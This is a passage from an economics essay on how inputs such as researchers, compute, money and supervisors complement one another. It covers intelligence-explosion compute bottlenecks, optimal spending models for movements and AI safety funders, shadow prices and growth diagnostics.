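| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 | no limit |

When the elasticity is near 1, small changes in it make an enormous difference, and economists' estimates for other industries are too rough to determine it that precisely. Davidson adds that such studies usually compare mixes of labour and capital that differ by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change the mix by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent new methods to suit the inputs they have, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.

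Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, which may be a poor guide to the effect of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median guess was six times as fast. The group was very small, but the factory studies do not cover this kind of change.

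Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible because abundant researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. A ceiling of at least 10 implies an elasticity above about 0.77, and Davidson's preferred range is roughly 0.83 to 1. The argument infers the elasticity from a judgement about the ceiling, so it cannot persuade anyone who finds a low ceiling believable.

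The CES function is symmetric, so if unlimited labour could speed up progress only sixfold, unlimited compute could also have sped it up only sixfold for a given staff. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than the workforce over most of that period. If labour and compute were strong complements, companies should by now be short of people and spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, but they have kept increasing that share. This is good evidence against a low elasticity for raw compute, but it does not apply to near-frontier experiments, which have not become more plentiful in the same way.

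The theory in Whitfill and Wu's paper makes the disagreement more precise. They let the quality of algorithms, A, improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant and L includes AI researchers, whose number grows with A because better algorithms let more of them run on the same chips. F is the CES function, φ measures whether past progress makes new ideas easier to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

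- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ is above 1
- if σ is exactly 1, when φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1, where γ is the weight of compute
- if σ is below 1, only when φ itself is above 1

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits F no matter how many researchers there are. The last condition is so strict that human researchers could meet it without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

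Davidson also counters that, even with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of experiments a company can run at a given level of capability. An earlier Forethought report notes that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past. If A multiplies both inputs, then F(AK, AL) = A·F(K, L), because doubling both inputs doubles F. Research effort then grows in proportion to A at any elasticity, and explosive growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1.

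This reply fails if research needs near-frontier experiments. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train the experimental model and the frontier model by the same proportion, but if the company uses the saved compute to train a bigger frontier model, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress, and that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

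Some evidence favours the sceptics on extrapolation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) presents research from the University of Chicago's XLab and reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. So the debate and the conflicting estimates both depend on how large an experiment has to be before its result can be trusted.

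Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Davidson suggests that an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 would make little difference in the early stages, but it would matter sooner than that, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

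### A model that assumes complementary tasks

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only humans can do the rest. Within a task that AI can do, human and AI work simply add up. Between tasks the elasticity is below 1, so the tasks that AI cannot do hold back the others. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, research output can be at most

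L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, this limit is 10 times L with fixed proportions, 100 times L at an elasticity of 0.5, and about 370 times L at 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's baseline.

For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more tasks and supply more labour from the same chips. Tadepalli calls these capability and efficiency. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, each task gets less AI labour. In the model, the return on capability or efficiency is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and both returns have to exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

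The elasticity of 0.61 is an assumption borrowed from Epoch AI's GATE model of automation. Every draw falls between 0 and 0.83, which treats the tasks as complements, so the results cannot be evidence that they are. Knowing the elasticity exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress. The elasticity affects only the capability return, which would still be about 1.35 in the baseline if the elasticity were 0 (fixed proportions).

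Tadepalli's model does not settle the argument between Epoch and Davidson, because it counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. It leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Newer estimates and better experiments

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list Whitfill and Wu's results as the existing data on this elasticity and call them inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are both co-authors. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, because companies otherwise choose their own mix. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also propose randomised compute budgets.

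The cheapest option in Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change to be informative. For a balanced company, the CES function gives these gains from increasing one input alone:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from doubling | Gain from a tenfold increase |
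|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 450% |
| 2 | 46% | 333% |
| 1 | 41% | 216% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A manager could probably say whether doubling the staff would achieve anything, which would test for fixed proportions, but few could tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain. The possible answers would be further apart for a tenfold increase, but managers have less experience with changes that large.

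A newer estimate covers a different pair of inputs, coding and the rest of a researcher's work. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. With fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double their code output, because they would move all the time they saved to other work. At an elasticity of 0.3, an eightfold rise would require AI to make coding 114 times faster, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. At 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and would take 17% of their time. Kwa considers figures more extreme than these implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

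This rules out fixed proportions only if a line of code does as much as it used to. Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function. Real output would then have risen about 4.4-fold. With coding still taking 17% of researchers' time, the lower limit on the elasticity would fall to about 0.4.

Other work assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 and estimates each input's weight. Besiroglu and colleagues argued in 2022 that deep learning had made research more dependent on capital such as compute, but later estimates of that dependence vary widely. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives capital a weight of 0.20, inferred from the payrolls of US research organisations. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt with a weight of 0.45 for compute, and Ho and Whitfill use about two-thirds. According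 to Whitfill, OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If it divided that money optimally between the two, compute's output elasticity equals its share of that spending, 0.59.

These weights matter even if the inputs aren't complements in the strict sense. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, a 10% increase in research labour raises research effort by only about 3%. In the simplest version of the model, Kwa estimates that researchers at Anthropic have become 2.83 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, this speeds up R&D as a whole 1.77-fold. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the speed-up would be 1.55-fold, and it could never exceed 2.2-fold however productive researchers became. So far, the gains from AI are too small to tell from the overall pace of progress which elasticity is right.

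### Does AI's work add to human research or multiply it?

Some researchers expect AI to do most of the work later, but they disagree about how valuable human research is now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online comment about AI alignment, describes two models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and human and AI contributions count towards the same total. Human research today is then a small part of that total. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge the AI's work, so the better they understand the subject, the more they can get out of every AI researcher.

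The additive model treats human and AI research as perfect substitutes, while the multiplicative model resembles a CES function with an elasticity of 1. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests that human expertise built today could be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the research. That would be true if value were proportional to output. If value were logarithmic in output, more AI labour would leave the value of human expertise unchanged in the multiplicative model, just as other people's money leaves a researcher's value unchanged at an elasticity of 1. In the additive model, more AI labour would reduce the value of human expertise.

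In Tadepalli's model, AI and human work add up within a task but complement each other across tasks. The evidence so far fits this mixture. METR (July 2026) described AI agents as better than humans at research tasks with small budgets and worse with large ones, because returns to spending on agents fall faster. One person replying to the comment on alignment research reports that language models are useful only on questions the user can almost answer already, which supports the multiplicative view. Another expects the need for human supervisors to pass quickly and would rather work on ways to check AI systems, so that people can safely use more powerful ones.

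### How much of this applies to AI safety research?

The estimates describe whole companies that build frontier models, and the output in the theory is better algorithms. None of the estimates isolates safety research, so neither 2.58 nor −0.10 should be used to calculate how neglected it is. Some safety work, such as policy analysis, needs hardly any compute, and its output may not depend on compute at all.

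What counts as one experiment also matters in safety research. Testing a safety method on a small open model gets cheaper every year, but if the method has to be tested on the most capable models, each experiment may become more expensive even as chips get cheaper. Two safety teams with the same staff and compute budget could therefore gain very different amounts from another researcher, and their elasticities could differ too.

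Those elasticities would be harder to estimate from prices than the companies' elasticities, because the companies can rent chips at a market rate. An outside safety researcher may be unable to buy access to a company's unreleased models at any price. A grant budget would then include little spending on access even if it were the input the researcher needed most.

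## What do spending models with separate inputs recommend?

Funders have to decide how to spend before anyone has measured these elasticities. Two models for altruistic funders treat the inputs separately and calculate the best way to spend over time, using an assumed elasticity. One divides a social movement's resources into money and people, and the other divides what an AI safety funder buys into research and influence.

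### Money and people in a social movement

Sempere (2020), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, models a movement such as effective altruism. Its members can work directly on problems, recruit new members, or earn money and donate it. The movement can spend money on direct work, spend it on recruitment, or save it. Direct work produces

Y = m^a · l^(1−a)

where m is yearly spending on direct work, l is the number of people doing it, and a is the weight of money. Recruitment follows a similar formula, with spending m′, people l′ and weight b, but with diminishing returns when both inputs grow together. The elasticity of substitution between money and people is 1 in both activities.

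Under the best plan, moving one person between activities gains nothing. Suppose a member who switches from direct work to earning would donate w dollars a year. Spent on direct work, those dollars must then achieve as much as the member did, which fixes the money per direct worker at w·a/(1−a). The same reasoning applies to recruiters, so

(1−a)/a · m/l = (1−b)/b · m′/l′ = w

If money and labour have equal weight in both activities, every direct worker and every recruiter should have the same budget, equal to one earner's yearly donations. A movement that gives each recruiter a budget ten times that of each direct worker could do better by moving money to direct work or people to recruitment. Sempere points out that the rule is necessary but not sufficient, since a movement could follow it and still save far too much.

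As long as some members are earning, the movement can exchange labour for money at the rate w in either direction, so a single total that values each member at w is accurate.

### Why nearly everyone starts by earning

Sempere simulated a movement with $10 billion and 100,000 members. Each year, its investments return 6%, wages grow by 3%, and 5% of members leave. An earner donates 5% of a $40,000 salary, or $2,000 a year. At first, the best plan puts nearly all the labour into earning.

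Sempere says this is because investments grow faster than wages. One earner's donations from a single year, invested for 20 years, would match what 1.8 earners could donate in a year by then. A patient movement therefore saves first and does most of its direct work later. Sempere compares it to a movement of airline pilots who, because their pay is falling, should earn money first and do direct work afterwards.

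Sempere's formulas and settings give an extreme plan, with first-year spending of about $5.4 million on direct work and $70,000 on recruitment. At $2,000 per person, that supports about 2,700 direct workers and 35 recruiters. The other 97% of members earn money to donate, although their donations total only a third of the investment returns on the $10 billion.

Small changes in the assumptions would greatly change this plan. The simulation uses an η of 0.9, where η measures how fast the value of extra output falls (logarithmic value has an η of 1). In another of Sempere's examples, η is 1.1 and spending on direct work grows by 5.1% a year instead of 5.9%, so the movement can start by spending roughly 15 times as much on it. Neither value of η comes from data. Sempere also set the constant that determines initial spending by trial and error, left out existential risks, and thought expert intuition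 might still give better advice than the model.

### What an elasticity of 1 assumes

With an elasticity of 1, each direct worker's budget should double if earners' donations double. If money and people were complements, that budget should rise by less.

The assumption also almost removes the effect behind this objection, that more of one input makes another more valuable. In Sempere's simulation, ten times as much spending on direct work raises the value of one more direct worker by only 12%. At an elasticity of 0.5, starting from a balanced mix, the same increase would raise that value by 93%. A movement that became rich would then have a much stronger reason to move people from earning into direct work.

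In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), Sempere and Trammell allow other elasticities and, in one version, let the movement hire outsiders. Their results apply to patient movements, those with a discount rate below r − γη, where r is the return on investments and γ is the growth rate of wages. The discount rate includes the yearly risk of catastrophe, of losing the money, or of members' values changing. With the figures from the 2020 simulation, the threshold is 3.3% a year, so a movement that estimated a 4% yearly risk of losing everything would not count as patient.

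A patient movement's membership eventually levels off while its money keeps growing. If it can hire, its members stop earning to give and do only direct work or recruitment. In the long run, nearly all its spending goes to whichever of those two activities makes it easier to replace people with money.

Trammell had argued in 2020 that earning to give was still valuable because a movement's ratio of money to people simply fluctuates, so earning would prepare for a time when money was short. Because of the model, both of them concluded that this argument was wrong. They still think earning can be worthwhile early in a movement, and were unsure whether effective altruism had passed that stage.

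The levelling-off depends on how recruitment works. In a comment on the post, Sempere gives an example in which recruitment depends on

1 / (1/l′ + 1/m′)

This is half the CES function with an elasticity of 0.5. With unlimited money it equals l′, so only more recruiters can increase it. If returns to recruiters also diminish and a fixed percentage of members leaves every year, departures eventually catch up with recruitment.

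Suppose 1% of members recruit, 5% leave each year, and the yearly number of recruits is 100 times the square root of Sempere's expression. Then membership cannot stay above 40,000, however much money there is. If the expression were √(l′m′) instead, which has an elasticity of 1, a thousand times as much money would support ten times as many members. So with an elasticity of 1, enough money can eventually fix any shortage of people.

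Sempere's files include an attempt to simulate complementary inputs, *Added constant Elasticity code*, which uses an elasticity of about 0.67 and gives 10,000 members a starting fund of $10 trillion. Sempere writes beside the figure that the movement needs this much to afford recruitment, and ten times more for a reasonable amount of direct work. Other settings also differ from the 2020 simulation, so the lower elasticity may not be the only reason the movement needs so much. The simulation starts with $1 billion per member, so no real movement could use its recommendations.

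Readers of the 2021 post raised several objections. MichaelDickens pointed out that members can leave the movement but its money cannot, although donors can lose interest too. He suspected that accounting for this could change both main results. Trammell replied that it would only lower the effective return on investments, making the movement more likely to count as impatient. Charles He doubted that long-run results apply to a movement about 12 years old, and thought a long rise in share prices and the cryptocurrency boom explained its surplus of money better than the model's limits on recruitment did.

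An objection from blonergan applies to the balance rule. Direct work can mean giving up 50–90% of a market salary, so many people who are glad to earn and donate may refuse to switch. If they refuse, the movement cannot exchange donations for direct workers at the rate w, and people willing to do direct work can be scarce while thousands of members are earning.

### Research and influence in AI safety

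Dividing money into spending and saving also hides the difference between spending that is a form of investment and spending that isn't. The EA Forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* argues that most "spending" by people who prioritise the long-term future is investment, because it pays for research, careers and community-building that should produce more resources later.

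Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, build this into their model. A single funder controls all the money for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, where AGI means AI with broadly human-level abilities. The funder spends on research or influence, and both accumulate. Research includes technical knowledge about safety, and influence is the degree of control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal connections or policy. Together they determine preparedness:

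S = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the stock of research, I is the stock of influence, and γ is the weight of research. This is the CES function again, and its elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). The probability that AGI goes well if it arrives now is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is, and S₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder chooses yearly spending on research and influence to maximise the average of Q over all possible dates for AGI's arrival, with a discount for other risks.

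The model has around 40 parameters. Cook supplied these guesses for some of the main ones:

| Parameter | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Money available at the start | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of that money at first | 20% a year | 5–40% |
| Growth of that money eventually | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Extra research per year from doubling spending on it | 23% | 7–52% |
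| Extra influence per year from doubling spending on it | 15% | 7–41% |
| Half-life of research | 23 years | 3.5–69 years |
| Half-life of influence | 2.8 years | 3 months–4.6 years |

Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

### How substitutability changes the advice

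Cook and Corlouer ran the model with four values of ρ. The last column below shows how much one more unit of influence adds to preparedness compared with one more unit of research, for a funder with nine times as much research as influence and equal weights on the two.

| Their description | ρ | Elasticity | Influence ÷ research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor substitutes | −10 | 0.09 | over 30 billion |
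| Poor substitutes | 0.001 | 1 | 9 |
| Standard case | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | Infinite | 1 |

How to split the budget between research and influence depends on ρ, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder has to spend quickly on influence, because more research adds almost nothing. Waiting would be expensive because, under Cook's guesses, gaining influence twice as fast in a given year takes 32 times as much money, and the price keeps rising. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which lasts longer and has less sharply diminishing returns.

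In the standard case, the money splits roughly evenly. These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, by the year in which AGI has an even chance of having arrived:

| Difficulty of success | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the AI risk community was spending at most 3% a year. They calculated that the best plan would beat spending a constant 4% a year by 39% if success were of medium difficulty and the median date were 2030, but by less than 2% if success were hard and the median date were 2050.

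These rates are far above those in Sempere's simulation, where the movement spends about 0.05% of its fund on direct work in the first year. The gap comes from the models' time horizons rather than from keeping inputs separate. Cook and Corlouer's funder has a deadline, because preparedness counts only if it is in place when AGI arrives, while Sempere's movement can plan for thousands of years.

### How much rests on guesses

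Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each parameter, and sometimes only five. Even the finding that influence is scarce depends on a guess, because Cook and Corlouer attribute it to their choice of γ, the weight of research. Their estimates of past spending were not very lopsided, at $198 million on research and $167 million on influence.

The standard ρ also fits poorly with the reason they give for it. They regard AI safety as mainly a technical problem that nobody can solve in practice without influencing AI developers. That describes complements, but a ρ of 0.3 makes research and influence substitutes. With equal weights, a funder with no influence could make up for it with ten times as much research. At an elasticity of substitution of 1 or less, preparedness would be zero without influence.

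The model's figure for starting money went out of date within weeks. Cook had counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the article appeared. Halving the starting money in the model lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%. There is also less time left to prepare. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 had eight years in 2022 and has about four in late 2026, which is less than any column in the table covers.

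In November 2022, Cook added a version that draws nearly all the parameters at random from ranges. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results support spending more than 3%, although Cook used few samples. They don't show how to divide the money between research and influence, because the constant-rate plans split it equally.

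A further extension, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), estimates what a funder gains from better forecasts. A funder who switched from near certainty in a 2039 median date to near certainty in 2027 could raise the chance of success by 35–40% by changing the spending plan. The gain from the opposite switch was 20%. Shifts in confidence of less than ten percentage points made little or no difference. Cook had less confidence in these results than in the original ones, and did not make the same calculation for ρ. That calculation would be worth making because changing ρ can shift nearly the whole budget from one input to the other.

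The model also conflicts with the assumption of logarithmic returns behind 1/R. If returns were logarithmic, every tenfold increase in starting money would add the same amount to the chance of success. In the model, increasing it from $40 million to $400 million adds about 5 percentage points, increasing it again to the standard $4 billion adds 22, and increasing it to $40 billion adds 35. This pattern comes from the S-shaped success curve, so a funder could misjudge returns even with a perfectly balanced mix of inputs.

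### What the model still adds together

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder buys all other inputs with money. Costs rise steeply if the funder spends quickly, which partly captures how hard it is to convert money into other inputs, but the model has no separate supply of people that could run out. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that real funders seem to lack the capacity to vet projects, and that grantmakers can increase this capacity over time. The model holds the returns to spending fixed, so it cannot show when a funder should hire grantmakers before making more grants.

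Money does become much less useful in their optional "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows AGI is close. Cook guessed that only a few researchers, perhaps inside the leading AI company, would then have the information and tools to do useful work. Doubling research spending in that period would produce only 3.5% more research. The standard results don't include this period.

The research stock is itself a total of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models that the funder can deploy. A community with plenty of knowledge and hardly anyone to apply it can therefore get the same advice as a balanced one. All three also share one half-life, which Cook based on a guess about how much of today's research on language models might still be useful in 2050, but researchers may change jobs long before their papers become obsolete.

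Cook and Corlouer's alternative model combines even more inputs into one stock of "things that grow", including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which a community can deplete to produce work that helps immediately. The recommended rate is 5–10% of the stock each year for a median date of 2030, and at most about 3% for 2040 or 2050. The model would recommend the same rate to a community with plenty of trust and few engineers as to one with plenty of engineers and little trust, although only the second could quickly put new safety methods into practice.

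## What can be used instead of a single number?

Adding inputs together can hide the difference between a community with plenty of trust and few engineers and one with little trust and many engineers. The simplest alternative is to list the inputs separately, which keeps the difference visible. Other methods try to estimate what one more unit of an input would do, using either such a list or signs of shortage. All of these alternatives take more work than a total, and several depend on numbers that nobody has measured well.

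### Reading a resource profile

A resource profile lists how much of each input a problem receives. The assessor chooses the inputs, counts each in its own unit, and notes how much is unused and how long it would take to get more. Readers then check whether the problem is short of what they can offer.

Here are profiles of two made-up problems that each receive $10 million a year:

| | Problem F | Problem G |
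|---|---|---|
| Project money | $6 million, of which $2 million is unspent | $2.5 million, all spent |
| Researchers | 35, costing $3.5 million | 60, costing $6 million |
| Supervisors | 5, costing $0.5 million, with no time for new staff | 15, costing $1.5 million, with time for 10 new staff |

A donor should look at G first, and an experienced supervisor at F. A new graduate has a harder choice, because F has money to hire but nobody to train recruits, while G has supervisors but no spare money. It might help the graduate to ask whether a donor is about to fund G.

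A profile needs no formula, but it gives no common score, so it cannot rank fifty problems. The amounts can also mislead if nobody checks whether an input is scarce relative to the others. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, compare schooling and income in several countries. By 2005, Thailand had only reached Ghana's 2000 level of schooling, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's had stagnated. A profile would have shown a greater shortage of education in Thailand. The two countries differed in many other ways, but the comparison fits Santos and Hani's view that skills hold a country back only when they are scarcer than the inputs that complement them.

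### Weighting each input

The corrected formula converts a profile into returns by dividing each input's output elasticity by its amount. But nobody has measured output elasticities for most causes.

A rough substitute is to ask people who know a field how they would divide its whole budget if they could start afresh at normal prices. In a well-planned budget, each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity, so the ideal share can stand in for the elasticity:

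return to an input ≈ ideal share ÷ actual amount

Field A has 90 units of money and 10 of labour. If experts would split its budget evenly, the estimated returns are 0.5/10 = 0.05 for labour and 0.5/90 = 0.0056 for money. These estimates are exact if the elasticity of substitution is 1. If it is 0.5, the true returns are 0.09 and 0.0011, so the estimate is a little over half the true figure for labour and five times the true figure for money. Labour has the higher return in both cases. The estimates are therefore good enough for a worker considering joining A, but they could badly mislead a donor who cannot pay for workers.

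Using 1 divided by the amount of each input, without the weights, is worse. If an assessor splits A's ten identical workers into two groups of five, the unweighted neglectedness of each group is 1/5, twice that of the ten workers together, although nothing in the field has changed. An assessor who kept dividing the inputs could make any field look neglected. With the weights included, each group has half the output elasticity and half the workers, so the return stays at 0.45/5 = 0.09.

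This protection requires many estimates. Comparing 20 causes by their totals takes 20 numbers. With five inputs per cause, it takes 100 amounts and, even if doubling every input always doubles output, another 80 output elasticities. The elasticities also change with the mix of inputs, unless the elasticity of substitution is 1. That much work makes sense for a shortlist but not for a first pass over many causes.

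### Shadow prices in a small field

Oxford Policy Management's *Why do we need diagnostics?* explains that comparing the shadow prices of different constraints identifies the binding one. A shadow price is what one more unit of the constrained input would be worth. For a field simple enough to write down as a model, anyone can calculate shadow prices by finding the best plan, adding one unit of an input, and measuring how much better the new best plan is.

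Suppose a field studies how infections spread in buildings and can run trials or write policy reviews. One unit of money is $100,000, and each supervisor or researcher also costs $100,000 a year.

| | Needed for a trial | Needed for a review | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project money | 3 | 1 | 60 |
| Supervisors | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Researchers | 2 | 3 | 82 |
| Value produced | 5 | 3 | |

The best plan is 15 trials and 15 reviews, with a total value of 120. This uses all the money and supervisors but leaves seven researchers idle. With one more supervisor, the field could average 14.5 trials and 16.5 reviews a year, for a value of 122, so a supervisor's shadow price is 2. One more unit of money would allow 15.5 trials and 14.5 reviews, for a value of 121, so its shadow price is 1. Another researcher would add no value, so a researcher's shadow price is 0.

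The field's total is $17.2 million, and a donor who looked only at that total would rate all three contributions equally. The shadow prices show that the donor should pay for supervisors rather than add project money if a supervisor costs less than $200,000.

Shadow prices are accurate only for small changes. If ten supervisors joined, a shadow price of 2 would imply a gain of 20. The actual gain would be 4, because the first two supervisors would take on all the idle researchers and the other eight would have nobody to supervise.

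| Input | Shadow price now | Shadow price after ten supervisors join |
|---|---|---|
| Project money | 1 | 1.29 |
| Supervisors | 2 | 0 |
| Researchers | 0 | 0.57 |

The same thing happens to real businesses. An article from the World Economic Forum (2014) reports shadow prices from experiments with firms in Sri Lanka and farms in Ghana. In Sri Lanka, a small cash grant had no effect on the value of extra labour to a firm, but a grant twice as large raised it by 46%. In Ghana, insurance alone raised the value of extra labour by 11% and did not affect that of land. Insurance and cash together raised the value of extra labour by 36% and that of land by 22%. Once the businesses had enough money to expand, they ran short of workers, and the farms also ran short of land.

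The Sri Lankan result is a problem for funders who like to start with a small pilot grant, because a pilot may reveal nothing about the shortage that a full-sized grant will run into.

In a real research field, nobody has a table of what each project needs, and projects can usually vary their mix of inputs. Assessors can ask people which trade-offs they would accept, as Bertolotti and colleagues did with professors. Assessors can also infer shortages from how people behave.

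### Diagnosing the binding constraint

Economists who advise poor countries have developed the most systematic alternative to a single number. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) starts from the problem that governments often receive long lists of recommended reforms but can carry out only a few.

In Hausmann and colleagues' model, correcting one distortion in an economy has a direct benefit, equal to its shadow price, and side effects on every other distortion. For example, cutting a tariff on car parts is normally a gain, but if a tariff on finished cars has already drawn too many resources into making them, cheaper parts will draw in more. Hausmann and colleagues think such side effects are nearly impossible to predict, so they advise choosing the reform with the largest direct benefit, which the side effects are less likely to cancel.

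Removing the largest distortion in an economy may do little for growth. For example, ending a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do little if firms have nothing worth borrowing for.

To find the constraint, an analyst works down a tree of questions. In a simple growth model, investment and growth rise with

r(1 − t) − i

where r is the return on investment, t is the share that taxes or other risks take from the investor, and i is the cost of finance. Growth might be slow because returns are low, because investors cannot keep them, or because finance is expensive. Each answer leads to narrower questions. If returns are low, for instance, the analyst asks whether the country lacks skills, roads or technology.

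Brazil and El Salvador show why the questions matter. Both grew slowly after major reforms and had low saving, low investment and little schooling. But borrowing was expensive in Brazil. In 1998, its foreign bonds paid about 12 percentage points more than safe ones, and its overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation. It also had some of the highest returns to education in Latin America.

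El Salvador had good credit, the lowest lending rates among 16 countries in the region, and below-average returns to education. When emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that more saving would help Brazil, whereas El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in. Comparing how much each country saved would not have revealed this difference.

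### Four signs of a real shortage

The 2005 paper left open how to choose between explanations at each branch of the tree. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) supplied a method, which later users reduced to four tests. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) applied the tests to electricity by reviewing 55 country studies. The last column below shows what the same signs might look like in a research field.

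| Test | Electricity | A research field |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow price is high | Power from a private generator in Uganda costs two to six times as much as power from the grid | Employers offer far more than the usual salary for one skill |
| Output moves with the constraint | Ghana loses at least 5.6% of GDP to limited and unreliable power | Results speed up when people with that skill arrive |
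| People try to get round it | About 60% of Nigerian businesses own a generator | Senior scientists do the missing staff's work themselves |
| Those who need it least do best | Firms that need a lot of power rarely open in Uganda | Groups that can manage without the skill grow fastest |

The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's illustration of the last test. Of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara, most are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, which suggests that the desert is short of water.

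Each sign can mislead if taken alone. McCulloch and Zileviciute cite research suggesting that many African firms would own generators even if the grid were perfectly reliable, partly for emergencies. Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7% a year even though only 24% of people were connected to electricity. Market prices can hide a shortage too. The Kyrgyz Republic had some of the world's cheapest electricity, but 40% of firms would have paid 25% to 100% more for a better supply. A university's fixed pay scale could hide a shortage of statisticians in the same way.

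Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner therefore treat the tests as evidence to combine using Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a cause after someone has observed its symptoms. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a field's main shortage is supervision. Overworked supervisors are a symptom that appears in 80% of fields with that shortage and 40% of fields without it. Seeing the symptom raises the probability to

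(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

Four independent symptoms of this strength would raise it to 87%. But if all four come from the same survey of managers, they may add little more than a single symptom would. The theorem also needs figures for how common each symptom is, which nobody has collected for research fields.

### How well has growth diagnostics worked?

The best-documented user is the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency that gives large grants to poorer countries. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* describes a study in which MCC and each country's government apply the four tests together before anyone proposes a project.

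The studies have changed what the agency funds. Bhatt (2018), in *Politics by Other Means*, compared 14 grant agreements that the agency made after a diagnosis with 19 that it made without one. With a diagnosis, the average number of sectors per agreement fell from 4.3 to 2. About three-quarters of the sectors funded after a diagnosis were ones it had identified as constraints, and the match became closer over time.

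Choosing more narrowly helps only if the choice is right. Center for Global Development's *Focus on Results* (2015), whose authors include MCC's former chief economist, reports that none of the agency's first five impact evaluations found significant evidence of higher incomes. Those projects came from five-year agreements made before MCC used diagnoses to design grants, so the results are weak evidence about that method. But they show that much can go wrong after a funder has chosen a sector.

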